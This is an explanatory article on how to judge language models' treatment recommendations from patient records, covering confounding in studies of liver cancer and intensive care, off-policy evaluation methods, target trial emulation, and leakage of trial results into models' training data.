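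The hazard ratio of 0.74 therefore largely compares patients who had surgery with patients who did not. Surgeons prefer patients whose livers can withstand an operation, and the registry data reflect this. Matched patients with early disease were younger (60.1 years against 63.5 on average) and had higher albumin and platelet counts, both signs of a healthier liver.

This may also explain why Gemini's adjusted ratio was closest to 1. Among patients with early disease who had surgery, Gemini recommended ablation for 465, Claude for 530, and GPT-4o for only 37. These fairly healthy patients were therefore counted in the mismatched groups. After weighting, the three models' ratios for early disease were nearly identical.

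For advanced disease, GPT-4o mainly recommended cancer drugs or supportive care, as guidelines do, but doctors often chose a local treatment for patients in better condition. Of the 3,270 patients whose treatment did not match GPT-4o's recommendation, at least 1,308 (40%) had chemoembolization, surgery or radiation instead. The cancer had spread outside the liver in 24% of mismatched patients, compared with 62% of matched ones, and mismatched patients had better liver function. Mismatched patients also lived longer, even though 857 of them received only supportive care when GPT-4o had recommended a drug.

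The method also makes a model look worse when it correctly recommends supportive care. If the model and the doctors agree that a dying patient should receive comfort care, the patient counts as matched and soon dies, which worsens the model's hazard ratio.

The usual table of patient characteristics can miss differences between the groups that vary by disease stage. Patients whose treatment matched GPT-4o's recommendation had healthier livers than the other patients in early disease and sicker ones in advanced disease, and these differences cancel out across the whole cohort. Average albumin was 3.73 in matched patients and 3.72 in the rest, and nearly 83% of both groups were in the best of three classes of liver function. Checks of such studies should therefore compare the groups within each stage.

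### How the researchers read the reversal

Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the doctors and models weighting clinical facts differently. They fitted decision trees to the doctors' choices and to each model's recommendations to find the best predictors. Cancer stage was the strongest predictor for the doctors and every model. After that, the doctors' choices depended most on platelet count and blood clotting, which reflect liver function, while the models' recommendations depended more on the size and number of tumours and whether they had invaded the portal vein.

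On this reading, doctors avoid surgery in early disease when liver function is poor, and treat the tumour directly in advanced disease when liver function is good. Yang and colleagues attribute the survival results to differences between patients rather than "the intrinsic performance of the LLMs". But they also conclude that the models may lack the contextual awareness needed for complex decisions. If differences between patients produced the survival results, those results can't support that conclusion, and the hazard ratios of 0.74 and 1.65 aren't evidence of good and bad advice respectively.

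The doctors' choices in advanced disease may still have been better than the models'. Treating the tumour directly may help patients whose livers work well and whose cancer has hardly spread, but the data can't separate this benefit from the better prospects that such patients already had.

The registry also lacked much of the information doctors use to choose a treatment. It had no imaging detail on where in the liver a tumour lay or how close it was to major blood vessels. It also did not record whether a surgeon could remove the tumour, what the patient wanted, or how well the patient could tolerate complications. The models could not use this information, and the researchers could not adjust for it.

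The way the researchers asked GPT-4o for recommendations may also have affected its answers. GPT-4o and the doctors agreed on chemoembolization for 2,079 patients, the same as the number of matched patients with intermediate disease, so GPT-4o probably recommended it for most intermediate patients and hardly anyone else. A model filling in a column for thousands of patients may apply a simple rule based on stage, and might do better if it assessed each patient separately.

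### How much bias could remain

The hazard ratios moved towards 1 as Yang and colleagues accounted for more of the differences between patients. For GPT-4o in early disease, the ratio was 0.63 before adjustment, 0.74 after regression and 0.85 after weighting. In advanced disease, it fell from 2.27 to 1.65, then 1.51. On a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling and a halving as equally large, weighting removed about two thirds of the apparent benefit and half of the apparent harm. Part of the change may occur because weighted and regression-adjusted hazard ratios measure slightly different things. A method that combines regression and weighting gave ratios of 0.79 in early disease and 1.57 in advanced disease.

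If recorded traits explain this much, unrecorded ones could explain much of the rest. A simple formula shows how large a hidden difference would have to be. Suppose that treatment has no effect but some unrecorded factor multiplies the death rate by r. If a share p₁ of matched patients and p₂ of mismatched patients have this factor, the hazard ratio will be roughly

(1 + p₁(r − 1)) / (1 + p₂(r − 1)).

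Suppose that having a tumour that surgeons can't safely remove doubles the death rate, and that 10% of matched and 30% of mismatched patients with early disease have one. Even if treatment had no effect, the ratio of the matched patients' death rate to the mismatched patients' would be 1.1/1.3, or 0.85, the same as GPT-4o's weighted result. A gap between 10% and 30% is plausible because surgeons turn away patients with these tumours.

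Only a larger hidden difference between the groups could explain away the result in advanced disease. To produce a ratio of 1.51, a factor that tripled the death rate would have to affect about 56% of matched patients and 20% of mismatched ones. A difference that large is less likely, although the recorded difference in cancer spread was about as large.

Yang and colleagues also compared patients who had received the same treatment. If a model is good at identifying who will benefit from ablation, patients whose ablation it recommended would probably outlive ablation patients in general. In early disease, their median survival was similar or lower. The same was true of supportive care in advanced disease. This suggests that matched patients with early disease lived longer because more of them had surgery, rather than because the models chose the right patients for each treatment. But this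 comparison is also confounded, because a model may recommend ablation mostly for frailer patients.

### Surviving long enough to match

Another bias arises when patients have to survive for some time before they can count as matched. Suppose a model recommends surgery for 100 patients and their doctors agree every time, but 10 of the patients die on the waiting list. The other 90 have surgery and count as matched. The 10 who died make up the entire mismatched group, even though their doctors agreed with the model. Researchers call this immortal-time bias because nobody in the matched group could have died during the wait.

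Yang and colleagues measured survival from the start of treatment, so the time matched patients spent waiting for treatment does not count toward their survival. But the registry lists the treatments patients received rather than those doctors planned, so a patient who became too ill for a planned operation would be counted under whatever treatment they received instead.

To check for this bias, the researchers ran a one-year landmark analysis. They excluded everyone who died within 12 months of starting treatment and counted survival from the 12-month mark. Matching was still associated with longer survival in early disease and shorter survival in advanced disease, so deaths in the first year do not explain the pattern.

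A landmark analysis does little to reduce confounding, because a patient whose liver was healthy at the start probably still has a fairly healthy liver a year later. It also changes the question by comparing only patients who survived the first year. Many patients with advanced liver cancer die within a year, so the analysis leaves out many of the people for whom the choice of treatment was most urgent, along with anyone who died soon after surgery.

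### Comparing the three models

A hospital choosing between models needs to know which model's recommendations lead to longer survival. Yang and colleagues took the 6,078 patients whose treatment matched at least one model's recommendation and assigned each to one model's group, choosing at random when more than one matched. After weighting, survival did not differ significantly between the three groups, either overall (p = 0.88) or at any stage.

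This is only weak evidence that the models are equally good. The match rates imply that each of these patients matched two of the three models on average. Many patients in GPT-4o's group could therefore have been assigned to Gemini's or Claude's instead, which makes the groups similar regardless of how good each model's advice is. The patients useful for comparing the models are those for whom the models disagree, but random assignment mixes them with all the others. The analysis also leaves out the 55% of patients whose treatment matched no model.

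Even a clear difference in survival would have been weak evidence about whether exam scores predict survival, because three models can rank in the same order on two measures by chance.

### Drawing outcomes from other patients

Researchers can also estimate how long all patients would have lived under a model's recommendations, instead of comparing patients whose treatment matched the recommendations with those whose treatment didn't. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* for HCC-STAR, a language model they trained on about 30,000 American liver cancer cases rewritten as clinical notes. They tested it on patients from 12 Chinese hospitals and report a median survival of 51 months under its recommendations, compared with 29 months under the Barcelona guideline and 32 under a Chinese one.

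No patient received treatment on HCC-STAR's advice. If a patient had received the treatment it recommended, the researchers used that patient's own survival. If not, they drew the survival of another patient who had received it. They did the same for the two guidelines' recommendations.

Suppose the treatment in the invented example is surgery, and 80% of patients with good liver function and 20% of the others get it. If surgery has no effect, 25% of all 1,000 patients survive under any policy. But 34% of the patients who had surgery survive, because most of them had good liver function. For a program that recommends surgery to everyone, the estimate uses these patients' outcomes and draws outcomes for the other 500 patients from the same group, so estimated survival is 34%. Estimated survival for a program that never recommends surgery is only 16%, because surgeons mostly chose the healthier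 patients.

In the same way, a patient with a failing liver for whom HCC-STAR recommends surgery could be assigned the survival of someone whose surgeon had judged the operation safe. How often this happened depends on how the researchers drew the outcomes, which they describe differently in two places. According to the results section, they sampled at random from patients who had received the treatment, but according to the methods section, they drew from clinically similar cases. Drawing from similar patients would remove some of the bias, but only the part caused by differences that were recorded.

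Cui and colleagues also excluded patients who died around the time of surgery from their survival analyses. If the 51-month estimate uses the same patients, as seems likely, then none of the outcomes drawn for it could be a death from the operation, which favours whichever system recommends surgery most often.

The researchers acknowledge most of the problem. They write that doctors often depart from guidelines for reasons missing from the record, such as a patient having too little healthy liver to survive an operation, and they call the estimates illustrative rather than causal. But the abstract's only warning about the 51-month figure is the word "hypothetical", and readers could easily take the figure to show a real gain of nearly two years of life.

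HCC-STAR's comparison with expert opinion is easier to interpret. On 60 selected cases, its first choice agreed with a panel of senior specialists 79% of the time, compared with 63% for residents and 67% for more experienced attending physicians. This is some evidence that its recommendations are sensible, but not that they prolong life.

### Two kinds of breathing support

In intensive care, outcomes come within days or weeks, but the same bias can arise. *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,261 intensive care stays in San Diego by patients likely to need a ventilator. Doctors had first tried either high-flow oxygen through the nose or noninvasive ventilation, which usually pushes air through a tight mask. A statistical model made a provisional choice between the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then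 checked this choice against guidelines and the patient's notes, and recommended high-flow oxygen, noninvasive ventilation, or either.

| Final recommendation | Device received | Patients | Later needed a ventilator | Died or went to a hospice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noninvasive ventilation | As recommended | 274 | 58 (21%) | 81 (30%) |
| Noninvasive ventilation | High-flow oxygen | 485 | 139 (29%) | 180 (37%) |
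| High-flow oxygen | As recommended | 188 | 46 (24%) | 47 (25%) |
| High-flow oxygen | Noninvasive ventilation | 17 | 9 (53%) | 5 (29%) |

Patients who received the recommended device did better in every comparison. The abstract highlights a 97% higher risk of needing a ventilator when doctors went against a recommendation for high-flow oxygen. That figure compares 9 of 17 patients (53%) with the 27% rate among all 205 patients who had this recommendation. With only 17 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the 53% rate runs from about 28% to 77%. Four fewer ventilated patients would have lowered the rate to 29%.

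The differences remained after Lu and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, organ failure and a risk score. The odds ratios for receiving the recommended device ranged from 0.66 to 0.72, but the upper ends of their confidence intervals were all close to 1. The researchers describe the analyses as exploratory.

Adding Claude to the statistical model doesn't seem to have made much difference. When the model alone recommended noninvasive ventilation, 23% of patients who received it later needed a ventilator, compared with 30% of those who didn't receive it, which is almost the same gap as with Claude. For high-flow oxygen, the gap was much wider with Claude, but that result depends on the 17 patients.

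In addition, most of the outcomes used to judge the statistical model had been used to train it. Lu and colleagues trained it on 80% of these stays, tuned it on the rest, and then applied it to all of them. If it had partly memorized which patients did badly on which device, its recommendations would look better here than they would for new patients.

Claude may also have had advance information about the doctors' plans, since some of the notes it read from the 72 hours before the decision may have mentioned them. Of the patients for whom Claude preferred high-flow oxygen, 92% received it, compared with 68% of those for whom the statistical model preferred it and 73% of all patients. Claude may have judged the patients as the doctors did, but a fair test would remove any statement of the plan from the notes.

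A review of 20 cases by three critical care physicians points to likely confounders. The physicians found that 19 of the recommendations followed the guidelines, but overall they agreed with only 13. They named possible reasons against noninvasive ventilation that Claude had missed, including confusion and vomiting blood. Lu and colleagues explain that doctors have to check for many such problems at the bedside, and that they often don't appear in the record in time. A confused patient may be unable to use the mask safely, receive high-flow oxygen instead, and later need a ventilator because of the illness causing the confusion. That patient counts as evidence for following Claude's advice, although following it could have been dangerous.

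### Large differences from older systems

The differences were even larger with earlier systems. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the recommendations of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a cancer treatment adviser, with those of a Chinese hospital's specialists for 235 patients with stomach cancer. The 128 patients whose treatment Watson recommended or listed for consideration survived for 30.0 months on average, and the other 107 for 16.4 months. The hazard ratio was 0.37 after adjustment for cancer stage and two features of the tumour.

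The treatments are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Of the 107 mismatched patients, 55 received a chemotherapy combination that was missing from Watson's options but Tian and colleagues consider similarly safe and effective. If those 55 died at the same rate as matched patients, the other 52 must have died at about 4.4 times that rate to produce the overall figure. A more plausible explanation is that the mismatched patients were sicker. More of them had the most advanced category of lymph node spread (52% against 38% of matched patients), and the analysis adjusted for overall stage but not separately for lymph node spread.

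Immortal time may have biased the comparison in the opposite direction for some of Tian and colleagues' patients, favouring the mismatched group. That group included 11 people with stage IV cancer who had surgery after drug treatment had shrunk their tumours. They had to survive the drug treatment and respond to it before surgeons would operate.

*Evaluating treatment strategies and machine learning based treatment recommendation system* reports a similar comparison for elderly patients with high-grade brain tumours. After 18 months, 34.9% of patients whose treatment matched the system's recommendation were alive, compared with 15.8% of the others. The system recommends the treatment with the highest predicted survival. If patients in the records it learned from lived longer after aggressive treatment partly because doctors reserved it for fitter patients, the system will tend to recommend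 aggressive treatment. The matched patients will then mostly be those fit enough to receive it, and their longer survival will seem to confirm the prediction.

### Testing the method with a bad rule

One way to check whether such a comparison is meaningful is to repeat it with obviously bad recommendations. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) did this for the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records of 19,275 intensive care patients. A program learned from these records what doses of fluid and blood-pressure-raising drugs to give. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the program's recommendations and rose as the difference grew, which seemed to support the program.

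The researchers then drew the same graph for a rule that chose doses at random and for a rule that never treated anyone. Both produced similar curves, and for the blood pressure drugs all three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so patients who received little or nothing had the lowest mortality. The program and the random rule mostly recommended doses that were small compared with the largest in the data. The gap between the recommended dose and the actual dose therefore mostly reflected how much the patient had received, and so how ill the patient was. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) states that higher mortality among patients who received doses other than those recommended is not evidence that the recommended doses are right.

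The bias can also make one program look better than another. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) compares two programs that recommend doses of sedatives and painkillers. Mortality was lower among patients whose doses of propofol, a sedative, were closer to one program's recommendations, and higher among those whose doses were closer to the other's. The program that looked safer tended to recommend lower doses. It may be safer, but patients who need less sedation may also be less ill, and that alone could explain the difference.

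Once the data are ready, running a bad rule through the analysis takes almost no extra work. For the Korean registry, researchers could label patients by whether they received the treatment recommended by a rule such as "surgery for every early-stage patient." If the hazard ratio were near 0.74, GPT-4o's result would show no skill beyond recommending surgery. For HCC-STAR, they could draw outcomes for a program that always recommends surgery. If estimated median survival under that program were also around 51 months, HCC-STAR's figure would be no evidence that its advice prolongs life.

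## Estimating outcomes had the recommendations been followed

Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation differ from other patients in more than their treatment, so comparing the two groups' survival reveals little about the model. It is more useful to ask how all the patients would have fared if doctors had always followed the model. Researchers treat the model as a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a treatment based on a patient's record. They then estimate the policy's average outcome from the records of patients whom doctors treated by their own judgment. This is called off-policy evaluation because the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated.

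Let x be what the record shows about a patient when the decision is due, a a treatment, and Y(a) the outcome the patient would have after treatment a. A rule π chooses treatment a with probability π(a|x), and its value is

V(π) = E[Σₐ π(a|x) Y(a)],

where E is the average over all patients. A model that always gives the same answer to the same record has a probability of 1 for that treatment and 0 for the rest. If Y is 1 for patients who survive and 0 for those who die, the value is the share who would survive under the rule. Every model gets a score on the same patients, so the scores can rank models against each other and against the doctors.

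Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, defines the outcome more broadly as the patient's utility, which for a statin would include side effects as well as strokes and heart attacks. Patients differ in how much muscle pain they would accept to avoid a stroke. Measuring survival alone leaves out these preferences, so a model can score highly for recommendations that many patients would refuse.

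### Weighting the patients who match

The value depends on outcomes that nobody saw, because some patients received a different treatment from the one the rule would have chosen. Inverse probability weighting estimates it from the patients who did receive the rule's choice, and counts each of them more heavily if doctors rarely gave that treatment to similar patients. If μ(a|x) is the probability that doctors give treatment a to a patient with record x, the estimate for n patients with outcomes y is

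V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)] yᵢ.

The ratio in brackets is the patient's weight. If doctors give a treatment to one in five similar patients, each patient who received it has a weight of 5 and also represents the four who did not.

In the example of the invented drug with no effect, the model recommends the drug for all 1,000 patients, but doctors gave it to 20% of the 500 patients with good liver function and 80% of the 500 with poor liver function.

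| | Good liver function | Poor liver function |
|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 100 | 400 |
| Survived | 40 | 40 |
| Weight of each patient | 1/0.2 = 5 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| Weighted patients | 500 | 500 |
| Weighted survivors | 200 | 50 |

The weighted estimate is 250 survivors among 1,000 patients, or 25%, which is correct. Without weights, the estimate would be 16%, the survival rate among the patients who received the drug.

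Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few patients with large weights can dominate it. The effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted patients who would give about the same precision, and its formula is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is a patient's weight. Here it is 1,000² / (100 × 5² + 400 × 1.25²) = 320, although 500 patients match. Other rules for the same patients give different figures.

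| Rule | Patients who match | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Drug only for poor liver function, as most doctors chose | 800 | 800 |
| Drug for everyone | 500 | 320 |
| Drug only for good liver function | 200 | 200 |

The estimate from the records is therefore most precise for a model that agrees with the doctors. It is least precise for a model that often disagrees with them, which might be much better or much worse than they are.

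### What has to be true

The estimate is correct only if the record contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Researchers call this the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Weisenthal points out that nobody can verify it from the data alone. For example, if a study of statins leaves out socioeconomic status, the estimate may be wrong with no sign of it in the data. Errors in the recorded traits also leave some bias, as they do in simpler comparisons.

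The estimate also requires that doctors sometimes gave each recommended treatment to the kind of patient the rule recommends it for. Suppose they had given the drug to only 2 of the 500 patients with good liver function. Each of those two would have a weight of 250, and the effective sample size would be about 8. Estimated survival would be 5% if both died, 30% if one died and 55% if both lived. If doctors had never given the drug to such patients, the records would contain no information about its effect on them.

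Finally, the treatment and its starting time need exact definitions. "Surgery" can mean removing a small piece of the liver or transplanting the whole organ, and these carry different risks. If the model recommends one and the record shows the other, the patient did not receive the recommended treatment. The model must also choose a treatment at the same point as the doctors did, using only what they knew then, and follow-up must start at that point. Otherwise, the death of a patient waiting for a recommended operation counts against the wrong treatment.

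### Adding a prediction of the outcome

Another approach is to fit a statistical model m(x, a) that predicts a patient's outcome from the record and the treatment, and then average its predictions for the treatments the rule would choose. This uses every patient, but the predictions may be wrong, particularly for treatments that doctors seldom gave. The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and corrects them with the weighted errors:

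V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) m(xᵢ, a) + [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)] (yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) }.

The estimator is called "doubly robust" because, given enough data, it is right if either the outcome model or the treatment probabilities are right. If the outcome model wrongly predicts 16% survival for everyone in the invented example, the first term is 16%. The 100 patients with good liver function who received the drug are weighted to count as 500. The prediction is 24 points too low for them, so the correction adds 120 survivors. The 400 with poor liver function who received it also count as 500. The prediction is 6 points too high for them, so the correction removes 30 survivors. The net addition of 90 survivors among 1,000 patients raises the estimate by 9 points to the correct 25%.

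Suppose the outcome model is right and the treatment probabilities are wrong. The predictions alone give 25%, and their errors average zero in each half, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If both are wrong, with everyone assigned a prediction of 16% and a treatment probability of 50%, the estimate is 16%. The method also doesn't protect against a confounder missing from the record, because that makes both the outcome model and the treatment probabilities wrong.

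### Ten decisions in a row

Intensive care doctors adjust treatment every few hours, and a patient's outcome depends on all of those decisions. To estimate a rule's value with weights alone, researchers multiply the ratios for every decision in a patient's stay. If the rule makes a definite choice at each step and agrees with the doctors half the time, only about one patient in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) receives treatment that matches it for ten steps, or about ten patients in a database of 10,000. The share would be 11% with 80% agreement at each step and 35% with 90% agreement.

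A rule that favours some treatments without excluding the others keeps more patients in the estimate, but their weights still become unequal. Suppose doctors choose between two doses equally often, and the rule picks the higher one 75% of the time. Each step multiplies a patient's weight by 1.5 if the doctor chose the higher dose and by 0.5 if the doctor chose the lower one. After ten steps, the effective sample size is about 11% of the number of patients.

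Estimators that combine weights with an outcome model reduce this problem by relying more on the model's predictions. Where few patients followed the rule, the result therefore depends mainly on how accurately the model predicts the outcomes of treatments that doctors rarely tried.

### Turning text into choices

All of these formulas require π(a|x), which a paragraph of advice does not provide. For example, "Give fluids cautiously and consider a vasopressor [a drug that raises blood pressure] if pressure stays low" could match several of the treatments in a record. Evaluators therefore need a fixed list of treatments and a way to map every recommendation onto it.

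Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, show one way to calculate how likely a language model is to choose each treatment. They divided the vasopressor dose over the next four hours into five levels, from none to the highest quarter of doses, and did the same for intravenous fluid, which makes 25 possible treatments. The language model has to answer in a form such as "V:2F:3", where the digits are the vasopressor and fluid levels. At each digit, the program keeps only the model's probabilities for 0 to 4 and rescales them to add up to 1. The exact probability of a treatment is then the probability of its vasopressor level multiplied by the probability of its fluid level given that vasopressor level.

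A hospital testing a commercial model may not have access to these internal probabilities. It could estimate them by asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers, or it could make the model pick one item from the list and treat that as a definite choice. If the model writes free text that a person or program then sorts into categories, the hospital should withhold the patient's outcome from whoever or whatever does the sorting. Otherwise, the sorter could put a vague recommendation in whichever category makes it look right.

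A fixed list also leaves out part of the advice. "Repeat the lactate test first" may be the best recommendation for some patients, but it is not one of the 25 treatments. Finer categories would capture more of the model's advice, but each would contain fewer patients.

### From the AI Clinician to language models

The best-known system evaluated this way is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It grouped the conditions of intensive care patients with sepsis and learned from past records which combination of vasopressor and fluid doses had the highest estimated value for each group. They reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations. In the same year, Gottesman and colleagues found that rules that gave sepsis patients random doses or no treatment could produce much the same pattern.

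Pei and colleagues describe a further weakness in the AI Clinician's design. A program that chooses whichever of the 25 treatments has the highest estimated value tends to pick ones that doctors rarely gave, because those estimates are the least reliable. Suppose 400 patients received one treatment and 85% of them survived, while only three patients received each of five other treatments. Even if every treatment has the same true survival rate of 85%, there is a 99% chance that all three patients survived on at least one of the rare ones. The program would then choose that treatment over the one given to 400 patients.

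Pei and colleagues' own system limits the search to eight suggested treatments at each decision. The suggestions come from Qwen3-4B, a small language model they trained to imitate the doctors' doses from 20 measurements written out as labelled text. A separate numerical model, trained on the patients' survival, picks the suggestion with the highest estimated value, favouring those for which its two internal estimates roughly agree. The probability of the final choice can still be calculated exactly. If treatments ranked at or below a given treatment have a total probability of F, and those ranked strictly below it have F⁻, then that treatment is the best of the eight suggestions with probability F⁸ − (F⁻)⁸.

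The records came from MIMIC-III. The researchers trained the system on 4,043 patients, tuned it on 450 and tested it on another 500, who had about ten decisions each. A patient who survived the hospital stay scored +1 and one who died scored −1. Both scores shrank by 1% for each additional step the stay lasted. The table gives the doubly robust estimate and the prediction of the outcome model alone.

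| Rule | Doubly robust value | Outcome model alone | Effective sample size (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' estimated habits | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Language model with selection | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Language model without training on doses | 0.181 | 0.308 | 2.1 |
| Program in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

The system did better than the doctors by an estimated 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and it also came out ahead when the outcome model was used alone. But the system's effective sample size was only 1.9, and one patient carried two thirds of the total weight at the end of treatment. The doctors' effective sample size of 500 does not show that the method works for them, because comparing a rule with itself makes every weight 1.

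Several other results suggest that the estimates are unreliable. Random dosing scored −1.498, below the lowest possible score of −1. The program in the style of the AI Clinician was far worse than the doctors by one estimate and better by the other. If the small discount for time is ignored, a value of 0.881 corresponds to a mortality of about 6%, but 15.2% of the test patients actually died. It is hard to believe that changing the doses of two treatments would prevent more than half of the deaths. Pei and colleagues warn that their values are not estimates of changes in mortality and ask for prospective testing before any clinical use.

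The confidence interval is narrow partly because the researchers resampled the patients but kept all the fitted models fixed, which leaves out much of the uncertainty. The outcome model accounts for 0.118 of the 0.214 advantage. The other 0.096 comes from the weighted corrections, which depend on very few patients for the language model's system. Agreement between the two estimators is also less reassuring than it seems, because the doubly robust one includes the other's predictions.

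Nearly half of the single-step ratios were so extreme that the researchers capped them at 20 or 1/20. The same problem affected a simple neural network trained only to copy the doctors. Its effective sample size was 2.5, because small differences from the doctors' habits multiply over a stay. Pei and colleagues also cite an intensive care study in which 2,531 admissions had an effective sample size of 3.3.

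The doubly robust value was almost the same, at 0.880, when the simple network made the suggestions instead of the language model. Any benefit therefore came from the selection by estimated outcome, and the study gives no reason to think that a language model proposes better doses than an ordinary network. Qwen3-14B, a larger version of the language model, scored 0.665 without any training on doses. This was close to the doctors' value and far above the smaller version's 0.181. The result is consistent with generally stronger models recommending better treatment, but two models with such unstable estimates are very little evidence for it.

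At a second hospital, in Beijing, Pei and colleagues prevented extreme weights by evaluating a blend of each rule with the local doctors' habits. They also considered only the five vasopressor levels. The language model's system scored 0.058 higher than the doctors, with a confidence interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Random dosing, blended in the same way, scored exactly the same as the doctors. Blending made the estimates stable, but it also made the rules too similar for the evaluation to distinguish the doctors' dosing from random dosing.

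*APRIL* (2025) proposes using a language model to estimate how patients would have responded to treatments they did not receive. This improved the outcome estimates for two routine hospital procedures with fairly predictable effects, most of all when the treatment rule being evaluated differed a lot from the doctors' decisions. The method seems less suitable for judging a language model's own recommendations. If both models learned from the same literature that a drug works, the one estimating outcomes will tend to confirm the other's advice, whether or not the drug works.

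### Designing the analysis as a trial

Many errors in studies of past records come from loose design rather than from the choice of estimator. Target trial emulation addresses these design errors. Researchers write the protocol of the randomized trial they would have liked to run, including who is eligible, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and what counts as the outcome, and then apply it to the records.

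For early liver cancer, the trial might compare surgery with ablation among patients fit for either, with follow-up starting on the day of the decision and treatment required to begin within 60 days. A patient who dies untreated on day 20 has complied with both plans, so researchers can count the death in both groups rather than in only one, as they would with the simpler matching method. To evaluate a language model, the protocol could compare "give the treatment the model recommends" with "treat as usual", and researchers would use the estimators above to calculate the result.

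The protocol does not remove confounding, because doctors still chose the treatments. Researchers can measure how much that matters by emulating trials whose results are already known. The RCT-DUPLICATE project did this for 32 drug trials, using American insurance claims (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). The team chose trials that claims data could plausibly reproduce, registered each protocol before looking at outcomes, and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics.

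The Pearson correlation between the trials' results and those of the emulations was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.91). It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the team could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16, though the team made this division after seeing the results. Two of the trials were still running when the team emulated them, and both emulations came close to the trials' eventual results.

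The individual results vary more than the correlation suggests. These are hazard ratios or similar ratios, and below 1 favours the drug under test.

| Trial | Condition | Randomized result | Emulation before matching | Emulation after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
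| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

In the emulation of the LEADER trial, matching removed most of a large bias. In the emulation of SAVOR-TIMI, it removed only about half, and a drug with no effect on the outcome still appeared to reduce it by 19%. In the emulation of IMPACT, a helpful drug appeared harmful.

The overall correlation also depends heavily on RECORD1, a blood thinner trial with a far larger effect than any other trial (0.25 in the trial, 0.17 in the emulation). Without it, the published estimates correlate at about 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. Emulations can clearly distinguish a very large benefit from a small one, but they are less reliable at ranking treatments with modest effects, which is what most choices between reasonable treatments require.

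In a broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 106 pairs of emulations and trials and found weaker agreement, with a correlation of 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs with closely matching designs. On average the emulations were neither too favourable nor too unfavourable, so their errors mostly went in both directions. This average does not show which way any single emulation is wrong.

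Study design explains some of the disagreement. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* re-examined the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. As Wang and colleagues summarize it, three features accounted for much of the variation: treatment that began in hospital, patients having to stop an earlier drug when they entered the trial, and drugs that take a long time to work. Unlike insurance claims, hospital records show drugs given in hospital, so the first feature may matter less in studies that use them.

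Almost all of this evidence concerns drugs. Only five of the 106 pairs in the review involved surgery, and only 11 used data from electronic medical records or other routine care. A patient's fitness affects the choice between surgery and a drug far more than the choice between two diabetes pills, so emulations comparing surgery with a drug may well be less accurate.

Wang and colleagues describe a sensible precaution of first reproducing a good trial, then applying the same protocol to patients the trial left out. A team with a liver cancer registry could try to reproduce a randomized comparison of two treatments before using the registry to score language models. If the team finds a benefit where the trial found none, its scores for the models will probably contain the same error. Even a moderate error matters, because two models that agree about most patients will differ only slightly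 in value.

### Trial results as the answer key

Another way to avoid confounding is to test the model on completed trials that assigned patients to treatments at random, rather than by a doctor's choice. An evaluator describes a trial to the model, asks which treatment did better and by how much, and scores the answer against the result. This puts no patient at risk, because the trial is already over. Kaul and Khurshid recommend basing more evaluations of medical AI on randomized experiments in this way.

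Existing collections of trial outcomes are poorly suited to this purpose. Kaul and Khurshid point out that these collections serve drug developers, who want to know whether a trial will succeed. One of them, TrialBench, marks a trial as negative if it enrolled too few patients. Another, CTO, infers some missing results from the sponsor's share price. Even an approved drug may only have beaten a placebo, so it is not necessarily better than the treatment patients already get.

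A model's training data may also contain the result it is asked to estimate. Trial results appear in papers, news reports, guidelines and exam questions, all of which developers use as training text. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), researchers trained two copies of a model on the same documents, but gave one copy additional documents stating how certain events had turned out. That copy's forecasts improved steadily as the number of such documents per question rose to 64, and did not improve on questions with none.

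Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, looked for the same problem in 675 late-stage cancer trials. Four language models estimated whether each trial had run to completion. When they saw only the design, without a title or registry number, they still gave the trial's exact eight-digit registry number in 43% to 69% of cases, though it can't be worked out from the design. Given only the number and title, the models predicted completion almost as well as when they saw the design.

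The trial descriptions also revealed results. For a finished trial, the registry lists how many patients enrolled, and a trial that stopped early usually has fewer than planned. Fezzi found that the ratio of actual to planned enrolment predicted completion better than a conventional statistical model that used all the listed fields. An evaluator can avoid this by using the registry entry as it stood before the trial ended.

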